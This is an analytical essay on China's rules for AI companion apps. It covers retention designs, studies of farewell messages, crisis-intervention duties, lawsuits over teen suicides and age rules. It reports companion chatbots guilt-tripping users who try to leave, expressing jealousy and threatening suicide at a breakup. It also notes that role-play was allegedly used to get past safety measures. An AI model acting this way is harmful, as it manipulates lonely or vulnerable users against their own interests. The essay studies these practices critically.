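Product teams build what the industry calls hooks. In a passage about companion apps sold mainly abroad, 刘 and colleagues describe a character that messages users who have not logged in for a few days, asking where they have been and whether they are seeing someone else. Other hooks are based on progress, such as functions unlocked by long use or payment. 林 and colleagues found apps in China that charged for access to intimate scenes in a story.

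Article 8(6) becomes relevant when the character itself sells intimacy, for example by telling a user who has just described a miserable day that it could hold her if she bought the next level. Listing prices for intimacy is not manipulation by itself.

Chen and Hiniker look most closely at such designs from the user's side. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared extracts from their chats. Companions repeatedly ended their turns with a question, so conversations had no natural stopping point. The woman on Maoxiang said that hers kept asking whether she really loved it, no matter how often she swore she did. Another participant's companion sent notifications while she was visiting her real boyfriend, asking why she was with a person instead of with it. When a third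 participant wanted to break up, her companion threatened suicide.

The researchers call these relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that serve the product at the user's expense by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The experience of the woman on Maoxiang shows why they work even on someone who recognizes them. She thought its unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, but still felt the companion might need company more than she did.

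Sixteen people recruited largely through online forums cannot show how common any of this is, and their accounts do not establish what the companies intended. The participant who received the suicide threat was talking to a character that another user had modelled on a mentally ill figure from a book.

Some of these designs are easy to leave out. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, advises designers to prevent characters from showing jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves, and from ever implying that they have needs the user must satisfy. Zhu Keli, who heads a private economic research institute, told 程 that the Measures require platforms to make such changes and weaken "one-way emotional catering" in the product itself.

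### The required interventions during one evening

Articles 18 and 19 set out what a provider must do while someone is using the service. They would apply, for example, when a woman opens her companion app at eight in the evening after a bad day at work and talks to a boyfriend persona until half past midnight.

At eight, the app must already make clear that she is dealing with AI, not a person. Article 18 requires "effective measures" for this, in addition to the labels that Chinese law requires on AI-made content, but it does not specify the wording of the notice or how often it must appear.

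A user might tell an AI persona that she has cancelled dinner with friends for the third time this month because it understands her better than they do. Under Article 18, a provider that discovers a user is tending towards overreliance or addiction must warn her prominently, such as with a pop-up, that the exchange comes from an AI service. The warning does not have to suggest that she call her friends. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of overreliance, so they must look for signs of it and cannot simply ignore such remarks.

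After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind each user to pay attention to how long they have been using it, whether or not anything seems wrong. A user who starts at eight in the evening and doesn't stop gets the reminder at ten and again at midnight. The reminder does not lock the app, and she can dismiss it and carry on.

Two gaps make the two-hour reminder easy to weaken. The Measures do not define "continuous" use, so a company could restart the clock whenever a user briefly puts down her phone. The Measures also allow the reminder to come as dialogue, so the persona may deliver it. For example, a boyfriend persona could tell a user that two hours have passed and that time always flies with her, which mentions the time but also gives her a reason to stay.

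Article 19 requires providers to make it easy to leave. When a user asks to leave through a window control, a voice command, a keyword or similar means, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. If a user types "I'm going to sleep" and this counts as asking to leave, the persona may not reply that it has one more thing to tell her. A company could argue that only a set command such as "exit" counts, but that argument is weak because the list of methods is open and people end conversations with a companion by saying goodbye. A brief "good night" in reply should be harmless, although a very literal reading of "stop" would forbid even that.

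Suppose a user stays away for three days and the persona then messages her to ask whether she has met someone else. Article 19 does not apply, because she is not trying to leave. A regulator would have to treat the message either as inducing dependence under Article 8(5), which requires proof of harm, or as evidence of a banned goal under Article 10.

### Evidence on farewell messages

Researchers also have the best evidence about the moment when users leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 percent, and it passed half in the longest conversations. The users most involved with a chatbot are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

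The researchers then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. PolyBuzz did so in 59 percent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The study's headline figure of 37.4 percent is the average of the first five apps; including Flourish would lower it to about 31 percent.

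Chinese companies make the two apps with the highest rates. PolyBuzz is one of the Chinese companion industry's successes abroad, and Talkie is the overseas counterpart of MiniMax's Xingye. The test shows that companies subject to the Measures at home have made the kind of product that Article 19 addresses. It does not show what Xingye does in China now, because it took place a year before the Measures applied and covered versions for foreign users.

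To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps, and participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative lines, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied that way.

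| Reply to the user's goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| It grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| It complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

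All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The hint of something left unsaid drew about 15 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye (the paper puts the increase at "up to 14×"), and curiosity explained part of that effect. With the other lines, people often wrote back in anger, and enjoyment explained none of the extra use. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, in which three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes with the chatbot as after fifteen.

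These experiments support Article 19 better than Article 8(5). They show that a few words can delay people who have decided to leave, without giving them anything they enjoy. But they cover only a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, the most effective line kept people for less than another minute and a half, and nobody became dependent or lost a friend.

The last column of the table supports having a rule. Begging and grabbing put people off, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to drop them. Hinting at one more thing did not raise participants' intention to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Competition between apps is therefore unlikely to remove this tactic, which was also the most effective.

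### Evidence on notices and reminders

段, 王 and colleagues assume that people who clearly know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become dependent on it. The evidence for this is poor, mainly because users already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot. One group first saw a label identifying it as AI, another saw a statement that it intended to persuade them, and a third saw neither. Even in the third group, 98 percent knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. People therefore learned almost nothing from the label, but disclosing the intention to persuade made them harder to persuade.

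Political persuasion differs greatly from attachment, but the result suggests a different notice for companion apps. Article 18 does not require apps to tell users that the company earns more the longer they stay, but such a notice would at least give some of them new information.

Users can also know that a companion is artificial and still feel that it exists. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study said that his companion knew she was virtual and so did he, "but I still feel that she exists". Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told the overseas edition of the People's Daily that as the relationship goes on, children may care less about whether the other side is a machine than about whether it answers.

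Two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, go further and argue that such reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They also think reminders may encourage more intimate disclosures, according to the public radio station WUWM (2026). Their paper is an opinion piece, not an experiment, and they call for research into how reminders affect the growth of dependence, Michigan State University (2026) reports. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) also questions what repeated notices achieve and suggests that they may deprive some users of the benefits of a companion.

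If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the weakest part of Article 18 is the warning for dependent users. A woman who has cancelled dinner three times to talk to her AI boyfriend already knows that he is software. A pop-up reminding her of this is useless, and may hurt her on a night when she has no one else to talk to.

The case for the two-hour reminder is stronger, because people do lose track of time. Nobody seems to have tested it on companion apps yet, so the nearest evidence comes from gambling. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 59 students played a virtual slot machine after setting themselves a spending limit. About 90 percent of those who received a pop-up about the limit kept to it, compared with 43 percent of those who received none. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online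 slot-machine pop-up* reviews studies in which questions about how long players had been playing and whether they needed a break changed behaviour more than information alone.

The students chose their own limit, whereas the regulator set the two-hour mark. A provider could partly address this difference by asking the user at the start of a session when she wants to stop, and reminding her at that time as well as after two hours. Even so, the comparison makes the reminder look more effective than it should. The students were dealing with money in a laboratory, while a companion chatbot, unlike a slot machine, may tell the user it will be lonely if she leaves.

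### The missing threshold

Zhang Linghan considers the unclear threshold for when a platform must act the greatest difficulty in applying the Measures. She told 林 and colleagues that no quantified standard exists for deciding whether an AI service "induces" addiction or whether a user's emotional state calls for intervention. A platform risks a penalty if it acts too late, but acting too early bothers users who are well.

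Hours of use are a bad measure of emotional dependence. The core users of one Chinese company's companion products, made mainly for foreign markets, spend 150 minutes a day on them, according to 刘 and colleagues. Someone who splits that into five half-hour visits never sees a reminder that appears after two hours of continuous use, while someone who plays through a fantasy story every Saturday afternoon does. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may reveal dependence better than session length. But only five of its dependent participants used chatbots for companionship, so the finding may not apply to companion apps.

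More data would not settle the matter either. Zhang Ying, in a legal commentary on Huxiu (虎嗅), points out that a user absorbed in a philosophical discussion and a user becoming dependent can look alike in behavioural data. She suggests that companies monitor conversation length, the frequency of certain emotional words and the share of negative feedback, and scan the logs for risky sessions. If that also takes human reviewers, small developers could hardly afford it. Companies would also be reading their users' most private conversations more closely in order to protect them. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), says regulators will keep facing the question of how to balance users' autonomy with their protection.

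*INTIMA* (2025), which Zhang Ying also cites as a tool for measuring a user's dependence, grades a chatbot's replies rather than its users. It records, among other things, whether a reply presents the chatbot as better than human company, encourages the user to keep talking after answering the question, or refers the user to a person.

That difference points to the best answer to Zhang Linghan, which is that a regulator can examine what a product does without first deciding how dependent its users are. Yao Rong told the People's Daily that pop-ups and a minor mode do not prove that a platform has done its duty, and that one must also ask whether the design induces people to keep interacting. Xin wants the principles turned into product designs that can be carried out and audited. An inspector could ask for the standing instructions behind the company's own personas, the timing and wording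 of messages to absent users, the targets set for product teams, and the results of trials comparing versions of the app. If a trial showed that messages expressing jealousy brought users back, and the company then sent such messages to everyone, its goal would be fairly clear.

Some of this needs no access to the company. De Freitas and colleagues measured how apps reply to farewells without inside access, using 200 conversations per app, and their two readers agreed on nearly every reply. A regulator would still have to choose how many manipulative replies to tolerate, since language models are unpredictable, but Flourish's score of zero suggests the limit could be low.

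Inspection is less conclusive about intent. A model trained on romantic fiction may object to goodbyes without being instructed to, and users write jealous personas because they like them. A high count of such replies therefore shows that the product is faulty but doesn't prove that the company had a banned goal, at least until the company has seen the figures and changed nothing.

Zhang Linghan's objection is therefore strongest against the dependence warning in Article 18, which depends on the user's condition, and against the need to prove harm under Article 8(5). It is weak against Article 19, because anyone can check compliance by saying goodbye to a persona and reading its reply.

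The Measures also do little to get the useful evidence to regulators. As Just Security notes, emotional dependence is not a separate item in the safety assessment that providers must file. Article 23 covers duration of use and protective measures, but not retention targets, messages to absent users, trials of different versions or how characters respond when users say goodbye. Regulators could request such material under Article 29, which obliges providers to cooperate with inspections. Zhang Li proposes that companies assess any design that might induce dependence or heavy spending before they launch it, and 董 and 汪 also propose risk testing in advance.

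## Self-harm, verbal abuse and users in crisis

The Measures address self-harm and suicide through two separate duties. Article 8(2) bans services from generating content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide, as well as verbal violence. Article 13 requires the provider to act when a user is in trouble, whatever the cause. If a companion responds to a desperate user by changing the subject, it has not generated banned content, but its provider has still failed to meet its duty under Article 13.

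### Content banned by Article 8(2)

The Chinese wording, which 郭 reproduces, covers two kinds of content. The first is content that harms a user's physical health, with encouraging self-harm and suicide as the example. The second is content that harms a user's dignity and mental health, with verbal violence as the example. Both examples end in 等 ("and the like"), so other content can qualify. A persona's encouragement to go days without eating would fall under the first kind even if nobody had mentioned suicide.

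Article 8(2) probably doesn't require proof that anyone was hurt. It describes a kind of content, and Article 30 sets a higher fine for violations that endanger life or health and have caused harm. That harm requirement would add little if every breach of Article 8(2) already required an injury.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft applied its bans to both users and providers. The final text binds only providers, so a user who prompts a persona to produce banned content no longer risks breaking the rule.

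Article 8(2)'s ban on verbal violence is awkward to enforce because it has no exception for consent, and some users choose sarcastic characters and enjoy being teased by them. A sensible regulator would not act against teasing that the user chose and can stop. Contempt aimed at a real weakness is harder to excuse. The student who forbade her persona to look down on her because of her leg would have a strong complaint if a new model ignored that instruction and mocked her.

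In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, the legal scholar 崔靖梓 (2026) proposes giving users separate, clear controls over the functions that most affect the emotional bond. A setting for harshness would fit that proposal and would record what the user had agreed to.

A character may also threaten to kill itself, as one did when a participant in Chen and Hiniker's interviews tried to break up with it. Such a threat fits better under the second half of Article 8(2), as content that harms the user's mental health, because it doesn't urge her to physically harm herself.

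### The Character.AI case

"Hinting" is the hardest of the banned acts to detect, as the American case that Chinese policy circles cite most often shows. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of long, private conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. *我们还是理性人吗？*, by Xin Yanyan and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), recounts the case from court papers. In his last conversation, Setzer spoke of coming home, by which he meant dying, and the character urged him to come as soon as he could. No word in that reply would trigger a filter, and only a reader who knew the earlier conversations would see it as a hint at suicide.

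His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to her complaint, he had told the characters of his despair and his suicidal thoughts many times. She accused the company of failing to detect the risk, block the dangerous exchanges, offer crisis resources, tell a guardian or pass him to a human who could help. Article 11 of the Chinese draft later required four of these five things, all except the blocking. The resemblance is probably no accident. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology cited the Character.AI lawsuits in an official commentary that accompanied the draft, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

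The company argued that the American constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this and let the product liability claims go ahead. 段, 王 and colleagues point out that she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google settled this case and four related ones in January 2026. Xin and colleagues describe the outcome as a platform bearing substantive responsibility. That goes too far, because the settlement did not determine whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

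### What a provider must do under Article 13

Article 13 first gives providers a general duty to promptly identify and respond to the safety risks users face, while protecting users' privacy and personal information. It then sets two levels of response, which シティユーワ法律事務所's translation gives in full.

Suppose a man tells his AI companion that everything is pointless and that he has been crying for hours. This is extreme emotion, so the service must promptly reply in ways that calm him and encourage him to seek help. Simply refusing to discuss the subject would not be enough.

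An hour later he writes that he is going to kill himself tonight. This clearly shows that his life is in danger, so the provider must step in with suitable help and promptly contact his guardian or emergency contact. The Measures don't specify what that help is. A crisis line would be an obvious choice, but the final text doesn't mention one. The draft required providers to offer a route to professional help.

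These duties begin when the provider "discovers" the user's state, but as with signs of overreliance, the provider can't avoid them by not checking. It would struggle to claim it didn't know if its own software had flagged the messages.

Lawyers read the duty to contact someone differently. 段, 王 and colleagues write that a provider must do so "where necessary". シティユーワ法律事務所's translation omits that qualification, so a provider must make contact whenever the danger is clear. If the man in the example begs the app not to tell his mother, the company could first see whether he accepts other help under the "where necessary" reading. The stricter reading is closer to the text, but it would require the company to call even when the call itself would be dangerous.

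Serious financial loss triggers the same response as a threat to life. The obvious case is a retired woman who tells her companion that she is about to transfer her savings to an investment adviser she has never met. A call to her daughter might save the money. Article 13 also covers losses that a user has already suffered, whether or not fraud was involved. Read literally, it would require an app to phone a man's wife because he confided that he had lost their savings on shares last month, or even that he had spent the money on the app. The Measures don't define "serious", and a reasonable reading would limit the call to losses that someone can still stop or that put the user in danger.

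### How Article 12 obtains a contact

Providers need contact details to reach someone in a crisis, so Article 12 obliges them to make an agreement with each user and require necessary information at registration, such as age and a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required this at registration only for minors and older people, although its duty to contact someone in a crisis applied to users of every age. Providers would therefore often have had nobody to call about other adults.

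In August 2026 a reporter for the overseas edition of the People's Daily found that EVE, MoMood and other apps were enforcing real-name checks. People who said they were adults had to enter their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number.

Article 12 doesn't require the provider to check that the contact's number works or to ask the contact whether they are willing to be called. A user who wants privacy can enter the number of a second phone of his own. Another may name her mother in good faith without telling her, so that the mother first hears of the app when the provider calls about her daughter's suicide. An honest provider would explain on the registration page when it will call and how much it will disclose. It could also let users change the contact later, since people fall out with those they once trusted.

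### The dropped human takeover

The draft went further than the final text on users who said they would harm themselves. The table compares the crisis provisions in the two versions.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme emotion | "Necessary measures" to intervene | Calming replies and encouragement to seek help |
| Danger to property | Preset comforting replies and a route to professional help | For serious losses, intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
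| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over once the user states the intention, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Once the danger is clear, the provider intervenes with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Contact collected at registration | From minors and older users | From all users |
| Major safety risk | If the user poses or faces one, restrict or end that person's service and report to the authorities | If the service has one, restrict functions or stop the service |

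The final text also dropped the human takeover from the safety assessment. The draft would have required providers to evaluate how they handled takeovers, but Article 23 refers more generally to identifying users in extreme situations, responding and intervening.

Winter news coverage, such as Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*, correctly described human intervention as a proposal. It misleads readers only if they mistake that proposal for the law now in force, as the Economic Observer did in July.

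The change in the table's last row has drawn less notice than the removal of the takeover requirement, but it may matter as much to a user in crisis. The draft's Article 23 applied to users with a "major safety hazard", which could cover someone at risk of suicide. A cautious company might have closed that person's account and reported them to the authorities. The final text refers to risks in the service itself, so a company has less reason to protect itself by cutting off a suicidal user.

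The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected to having a person take over the conversation. According to Singer and Sheehan, he argued that a stranger suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. A user in crisis would learn that someone has been reading her messages, and she may close the app or hide such thoughts from it next time.

Singer and Sheehan also called the takeover logistically complicated. A company would need trained staff available at any hour who could read weeks of conversation in minutes and then write to a person in acute danger. Regulators may have dropped the duty because of the cost. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* presents a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, who expected AI companies to object to the draft's heavy obligations and the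 final version to change significantly. Regulators had also softened the 2023 rules on generative AI between the draft and the final text. But Chen's main example was consent to the use of chats for training, and neither Chen nor ChinAI explains why the takeover duty was dropped.

There is a good case for keeping a human involved, because a person can ask what the user meant, notice when the answer doesn't fit, and judge whether calling the family would help. Zhang Ying, in the legal commentary on 虎嗅, notes that generative AI can simulate empathy and respond to distress but has no clinical judgement or duty of care. 崔靖梓 wants services used for psychological support to disclose clearly that they have no professional qualification, so that users don't wrongly rely on them. Such a notice is useful in ordinary conversations, but it doesn't help someone who needs qualified help immediately.

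Daum's objection also applies to the duty that survived, because calling a relative brings another person into a private matter too. The relative knows the user, may live with them and will remain in their life, which for many people is more frightening than a stranger in the chat. The regulators kept the call but dropped the takeover, which was the only point at which the draft guaranteed that a human would look at the conversation.

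A human can check an alert without entering the chat. OpenAI does something similar for teenagers. According to Just Security, its systems and trained reviewers may trigger a notice to linked parents in cases of acute distress and, in rare cases, to the police. The Measures permit such a review but don't require it. Article 9 does require providers to employ content-management staff suited to the size and type of the service, so a regulator could reasonably ask what those staff do when an alert comes in.

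### Evidence on how chatbots handle warnings

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Xin and colleagues' summary of the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. ChatGPT used words related to suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. His parents say that none of this led the company to intervene.

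OpenAI replies that he bypassed its safeguards, partly through role-play, and that he had been seriously suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. The case had not reached trial when Xin and colleagues published their account in July 2026. The figures come from one side of the lawsuit, but if they are right, the failure came after the risk was detected.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI tested safety almost entirely with isolated questions. Such tests don't measure how a conversation drifts when a user returns every night, which matters for companion apps because their appeal is the long relationship. A useful test would run for weeks and simulate a user who gradually becomes more desperate.

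A review published in February 2026, which Zhang Ying cites, analysed 71 news reports describing 36 mental health crises linked to generative AI chatbots. The crises included suicides, admissions to psychiatric hospitals and symptoms resembling psychosis. Journalists report the worst cases, so the review can't show how often a chatbot makes a crisis worse or helps someone through it.

None of this evidence shows how Maoxiang or Xingye responds to a suicidal user. Providers must cover their crisis responses in their safety assessments, but the Measures don't require them to publish the results. Outside researchers could test the apps with simulated users, much as De Freitas and colleagues tested how apps respond to goodbyes, as long as the tests didn't trigger calls to real people.

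### False alarms and calls to relatives

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. For example, a service might have 10 million users, of whom 0.15 percent, or 15,000 people, are at risk of suicide in a given period. Its detector might find 90 percent of those at risk and wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any Chinese app.

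The detector then finds 13,500 of the 15,000 and misses 1,500. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,985,000 users, which adds 99,850 false alerts. About 12 percent of the 113,350 alerts are correct. If the company called a relative after each alert, about seven in eight calls would concern someone who was not at risk.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, human reviewers check every alert and confirm 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false alarms.

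| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 13,500 | 99,850 | 12% |
| 1% of users at risk instead of 0.15% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% false alarms instead of 1% | 13,500 | 9,985 | 57% |
| Human check of every alert | 12,150 | 4,993 | 71% |

The human check helps most, but at ten minutes per alert it would take about 18,900 hours, a month's work for more than 110 full-time reviewers. It would also miss another 1,350 people who were really in danger, and strangers would read very private chats.

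Claims about a detector's accuracy can hide all this. According to Xin and colleagues, OpenAI has put the accuracy of its self-harm detection at up to 99.8 percent. If 0.15 percent of users are at risk, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.85 percent of users correctly while missing everyone who is at risk. Regulators should therefore ask for both the share of real cases that a system finds and the share of its alerts that are correct.

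Saving a life is worth many false alarms and some embarrassment, and this argument is strong for the first level of Article 13. A kind reply does almost no harm to someone who turns out to be fine, so a provider can set the threshold low. A mistaken call to a relative does more harm because it reveals that the user has an AI companion and suggests that she is suicidal. She may never confide in anyone through that app again. If the false alarms fell on different people each month, more than a tenth of users who were never at risk would be flagged within a year.

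Article 13 allows for this difference because it requires the call only when the danger is clear. A high threshold misses more individual messages, but a person in crisis usually sends more than one. In Adam Raine's case, a system that ignored every flag below 90 percent confidence would have dropped 354 of the 377 flags but still had 23 occasions to alert his parents. The number of flags per week also rose, a warning sign that could be seen only by looking across messages.

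董 and 汪 criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable users by too simple a standard, and propose adding mental state as a criterion. The special protections depend on age, so a 35-year-old man with severe depression gets none of them until he shows signs of a crisis. In the calculation, knowing who is ill would make alerts more reliable, because a larger share of that group is at risk. But the company would have to collect or guess people's diagnoses. It would be better to let users volunteer the information and choose in advance what the app should do if they get worse.

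### Fiction, jokes and dangerous relatives

Neither Article 8(2) nor Article 13 has an exception for fiction, though many people write stories with their AI companions and some of those stories include suicide. A persona can explain the death of the ancient poet Qu Yuan, whose suicide the Dragon Boat Festival commemorates, without encouraging anyone to copy it. The ban on "glorifying" suicide is harder to apply here, because admiration for Qu Yuan is part of the tradition. The ban makes sense if it covers presenting suicide to the user as noble or desirable but allows grief and respect.

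A blanket exception for fiction would be dangerous. OpenAI argues in its own defence that role-play was one of the ways Adam Raine got past the safeguards. Suppose a user's heroine has the user's job, debts and ex-boyfriend, and plans to die on Friday. The persona should step out of the story and ask how the user is. It should also refuse to give practical details about methods in any story, because a scene rarely needs them. The plot alone is not a clear enough sign of danger to justify calling the user's family, but the user's answer may be.

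Jokes are more of a problem for detection than for the law. Someone who writes "kill me now" about a Monday meeting hasn't clearly shown that his life is in danger, so the service shouldn't contact his family. A companion app with a history of his jokes can recognise one more reliably than a keyword filter, but that history can also mislead it if he has joked this way for months and now means it. The simplest remedy is for the app to ask whether he is joking. If it shows a solemn warning every time, he will learn to avoid those words even when he means them.

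The hardest case is a user whose guardian is the abuser. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells an AI study companion that her stepfather beats her and that she wants to die tonight. Article 13 requires the provider to contact her guardian or emergency contact, and makes no exception for a guardian who is the source of the danger. If the stepfather's number is the only one on file, following the rule could lead him to beat her again for telling someone.

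The word "or" allows the provider to call the emergency contact instead, perhaps an aunt or a teacher. But Article 12 uses the same "or", so an app may collect only a guardian's number. Providers could prevent much of the problem by asking for two contacts from different households and letting users mark someone as unsafe to call. When no safe contact exists, calling the police or a child protection service would be better than calling the stepfather. The Measures neither mention that option nor rule it out, so a company that chose it would have to defend breaching the literal duty to contact the people on file.

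An adult can face the same danger from a husband she named as her emergency contact years ago. Even when the contact is safe, the caller only needs to say that she may be in immediate danger and that someone should go to her now, and doesn't need to share the chat records.

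## Children and teenagers

Article 14 forbids companies to offer an AI husband or an AI mother to anyone under 18. Adults may have either, provided the company follows the rules on manipulation and crises. The ban is one of the clearest in the Measures, and Chinese newspapers have repeatedly tested whether companies comply with it.

### The age rules

According to City-Yuwa Partners' translation, Article 14 bans providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. A parent cannot waive the ban. Providers need consent from a parent or guardian to offer any other human-like interactive service to a child under 14.

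Providers must also set up a minor mode with regular reality reminders and time limits. It must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. An overview is less detailed than a transcript, so a father could learn that his daughter spent nine hours on the app this week without reading what she wrote. The Measures set no specific limits in minutes or yuan. They describe the reminders and time limits as "options", so a company could argue that it complies even if nobody has switched them on.

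Article 8(4) also bars providers from generating content for minors that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, cause extreme emotions or encourage bad habits. Because the ban covers content that only might have these effects, a persona that dares a 13-year-old to climb onto a roof breaks the rule even if the child doesn't do it. The ban applies to an AI physics tutor as well as an AI friend, provided the tutor falls under the Measures. "Extreme emotions" is vague, and an official who read it very literally could apply it to a sad story.

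Article 17 requires a guardian's consent before a provider handles the personal information of a child under 14. A child cannot chat with a persona without giving it some personal information, so guardians will usually give the two consents together. Providers must also audit how they handle all minors' information, or hire a specialist to do so. The draft required this audit every year, while the final text refers to national rules. The change is small because the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace already require a yearly audit.

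The larger change concerns companionship itself, which the CAC's draft allowed for minors of any age if a guardian agreed.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner or relative for a minor | Allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | Banned |
| Other emotional companionship, under 14 | Guardian's explicit consent | Guardian's consent |
| Other emotional companionship, 14 to 17 | Guardian's explicit consent | No consent required |
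| Switch to minor mode | When the provider identifies a suspected minor | When the provider identifies a minor; other measures under national rules may replace the switch |
| Safety alerts to guardians | In real time | No timing given |

The final text is stricter than the draft on romance but looser on friendship, although news reports presented it as the stricter version. Under the draft, a 15-year-old would have needed a parent's permission to talk to an AI friend. She no longer does, but Article 12 still requires the app to ask for a guardian or emergency contact.

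### What counts as a virtual intimate relationship

The Measures give two examples, relatives and partners, followed by "and the like". What teenagers can still use will depend on how broadly that phrase is interpreted.

**A virtual best friend** is probably lawful, although psychologists count close friendship as an intimate relationship and the ban on virtual intimate relationships could be read to cover it. Article 14 also regulates "other" human-like services for children under 14, and every service under the Measures involves sustained emotional interaction. If friendship counted as intimate, that rule would apply to almost nothing. But if a virtual friend makes a child promise to have no other friends, a regulator could reasonably treat the relationship as that of a couple, because it demands the same exclusiveness.

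Calling a character "older sister" does not by itself make her a relative, because Chinese children use the term for many unrelated young women. A museum guide called Sister Lin is not a relative, but a character who says that Mum and Dad are out and she is in charge tonight plainly is. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) found many personas presented as older brothers, guardians or family members under romance tags, some with hundreds of thousands of conversations. Offering one of these to a minor would break the ban whether the character is treated as a relative or as a romantic partner.

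Article 8(5) covers excessive praise, such as an AI tutor calling every essay brilliant. Such praise alone doesn't make the tutor a partner under Article 14. That article applies when the praise becomes romantic, for instance if the tutor tells a pupil that it thinks of her between lessons.

Article 14 allows a persona to tell a minor a story with a romantic subplot, as long as the romance is between other people. For example, a persona may tell a 16-year-old about two classmates who fall in love. But if the user plays one classmate and the persona plays the other, night after night, the story has become a romantic relationship between the user and the persona, which the article does not allow.

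A copy of a real parent is the most uncomfortable case. The Zhoushan Evening News's *“AI带娃”靠谱吗？* (2025) described tools that clone a parent's voice and manner so that an "emotional stand-in" can talk with the child. A mother working in another city might make one with the best intentions, but it is still a virtual relative, and her consent doesn't change how the Measures apply to it.

### How providers identify minors

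Article 14 requires providers to take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting their privacy, but leaves the method to them. The simplest method is to ask users their age. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the platform "may" require age verification, and that users could trigger minor mode by declaring themselves underage. In some apps the lowest age a user can enter is 18, according to the Beijing News in *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), so children who use them are recorded as adults.

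A real-name check can establish the age of an identity card's holder, because the card number contains a date of birth, but it can't establish whether the holder is the person using the phone. Zhou Qi, a pupil in her last year of junior secondary school, told the Beijing News that she had four accounts on one companion app. When the app began requiring real names, she used the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister for three adult accounts. She spends two or three hours a day on the app in term time and at least five in the holidays, and describes herself as emotionally dependent. Her parents don't know, and she said they would stop her if they did.

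A face scan would make this harder, though a child could still persuade a parent to do one scan. In *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026), industry commentator Zhang Shule suggested to Beijing Daily that platforms ask for scans at irregular intervals when an account looks suspicious. That would probably catch Zhou Qi, but it would also give face scans to companies that already store users' romantic messages.

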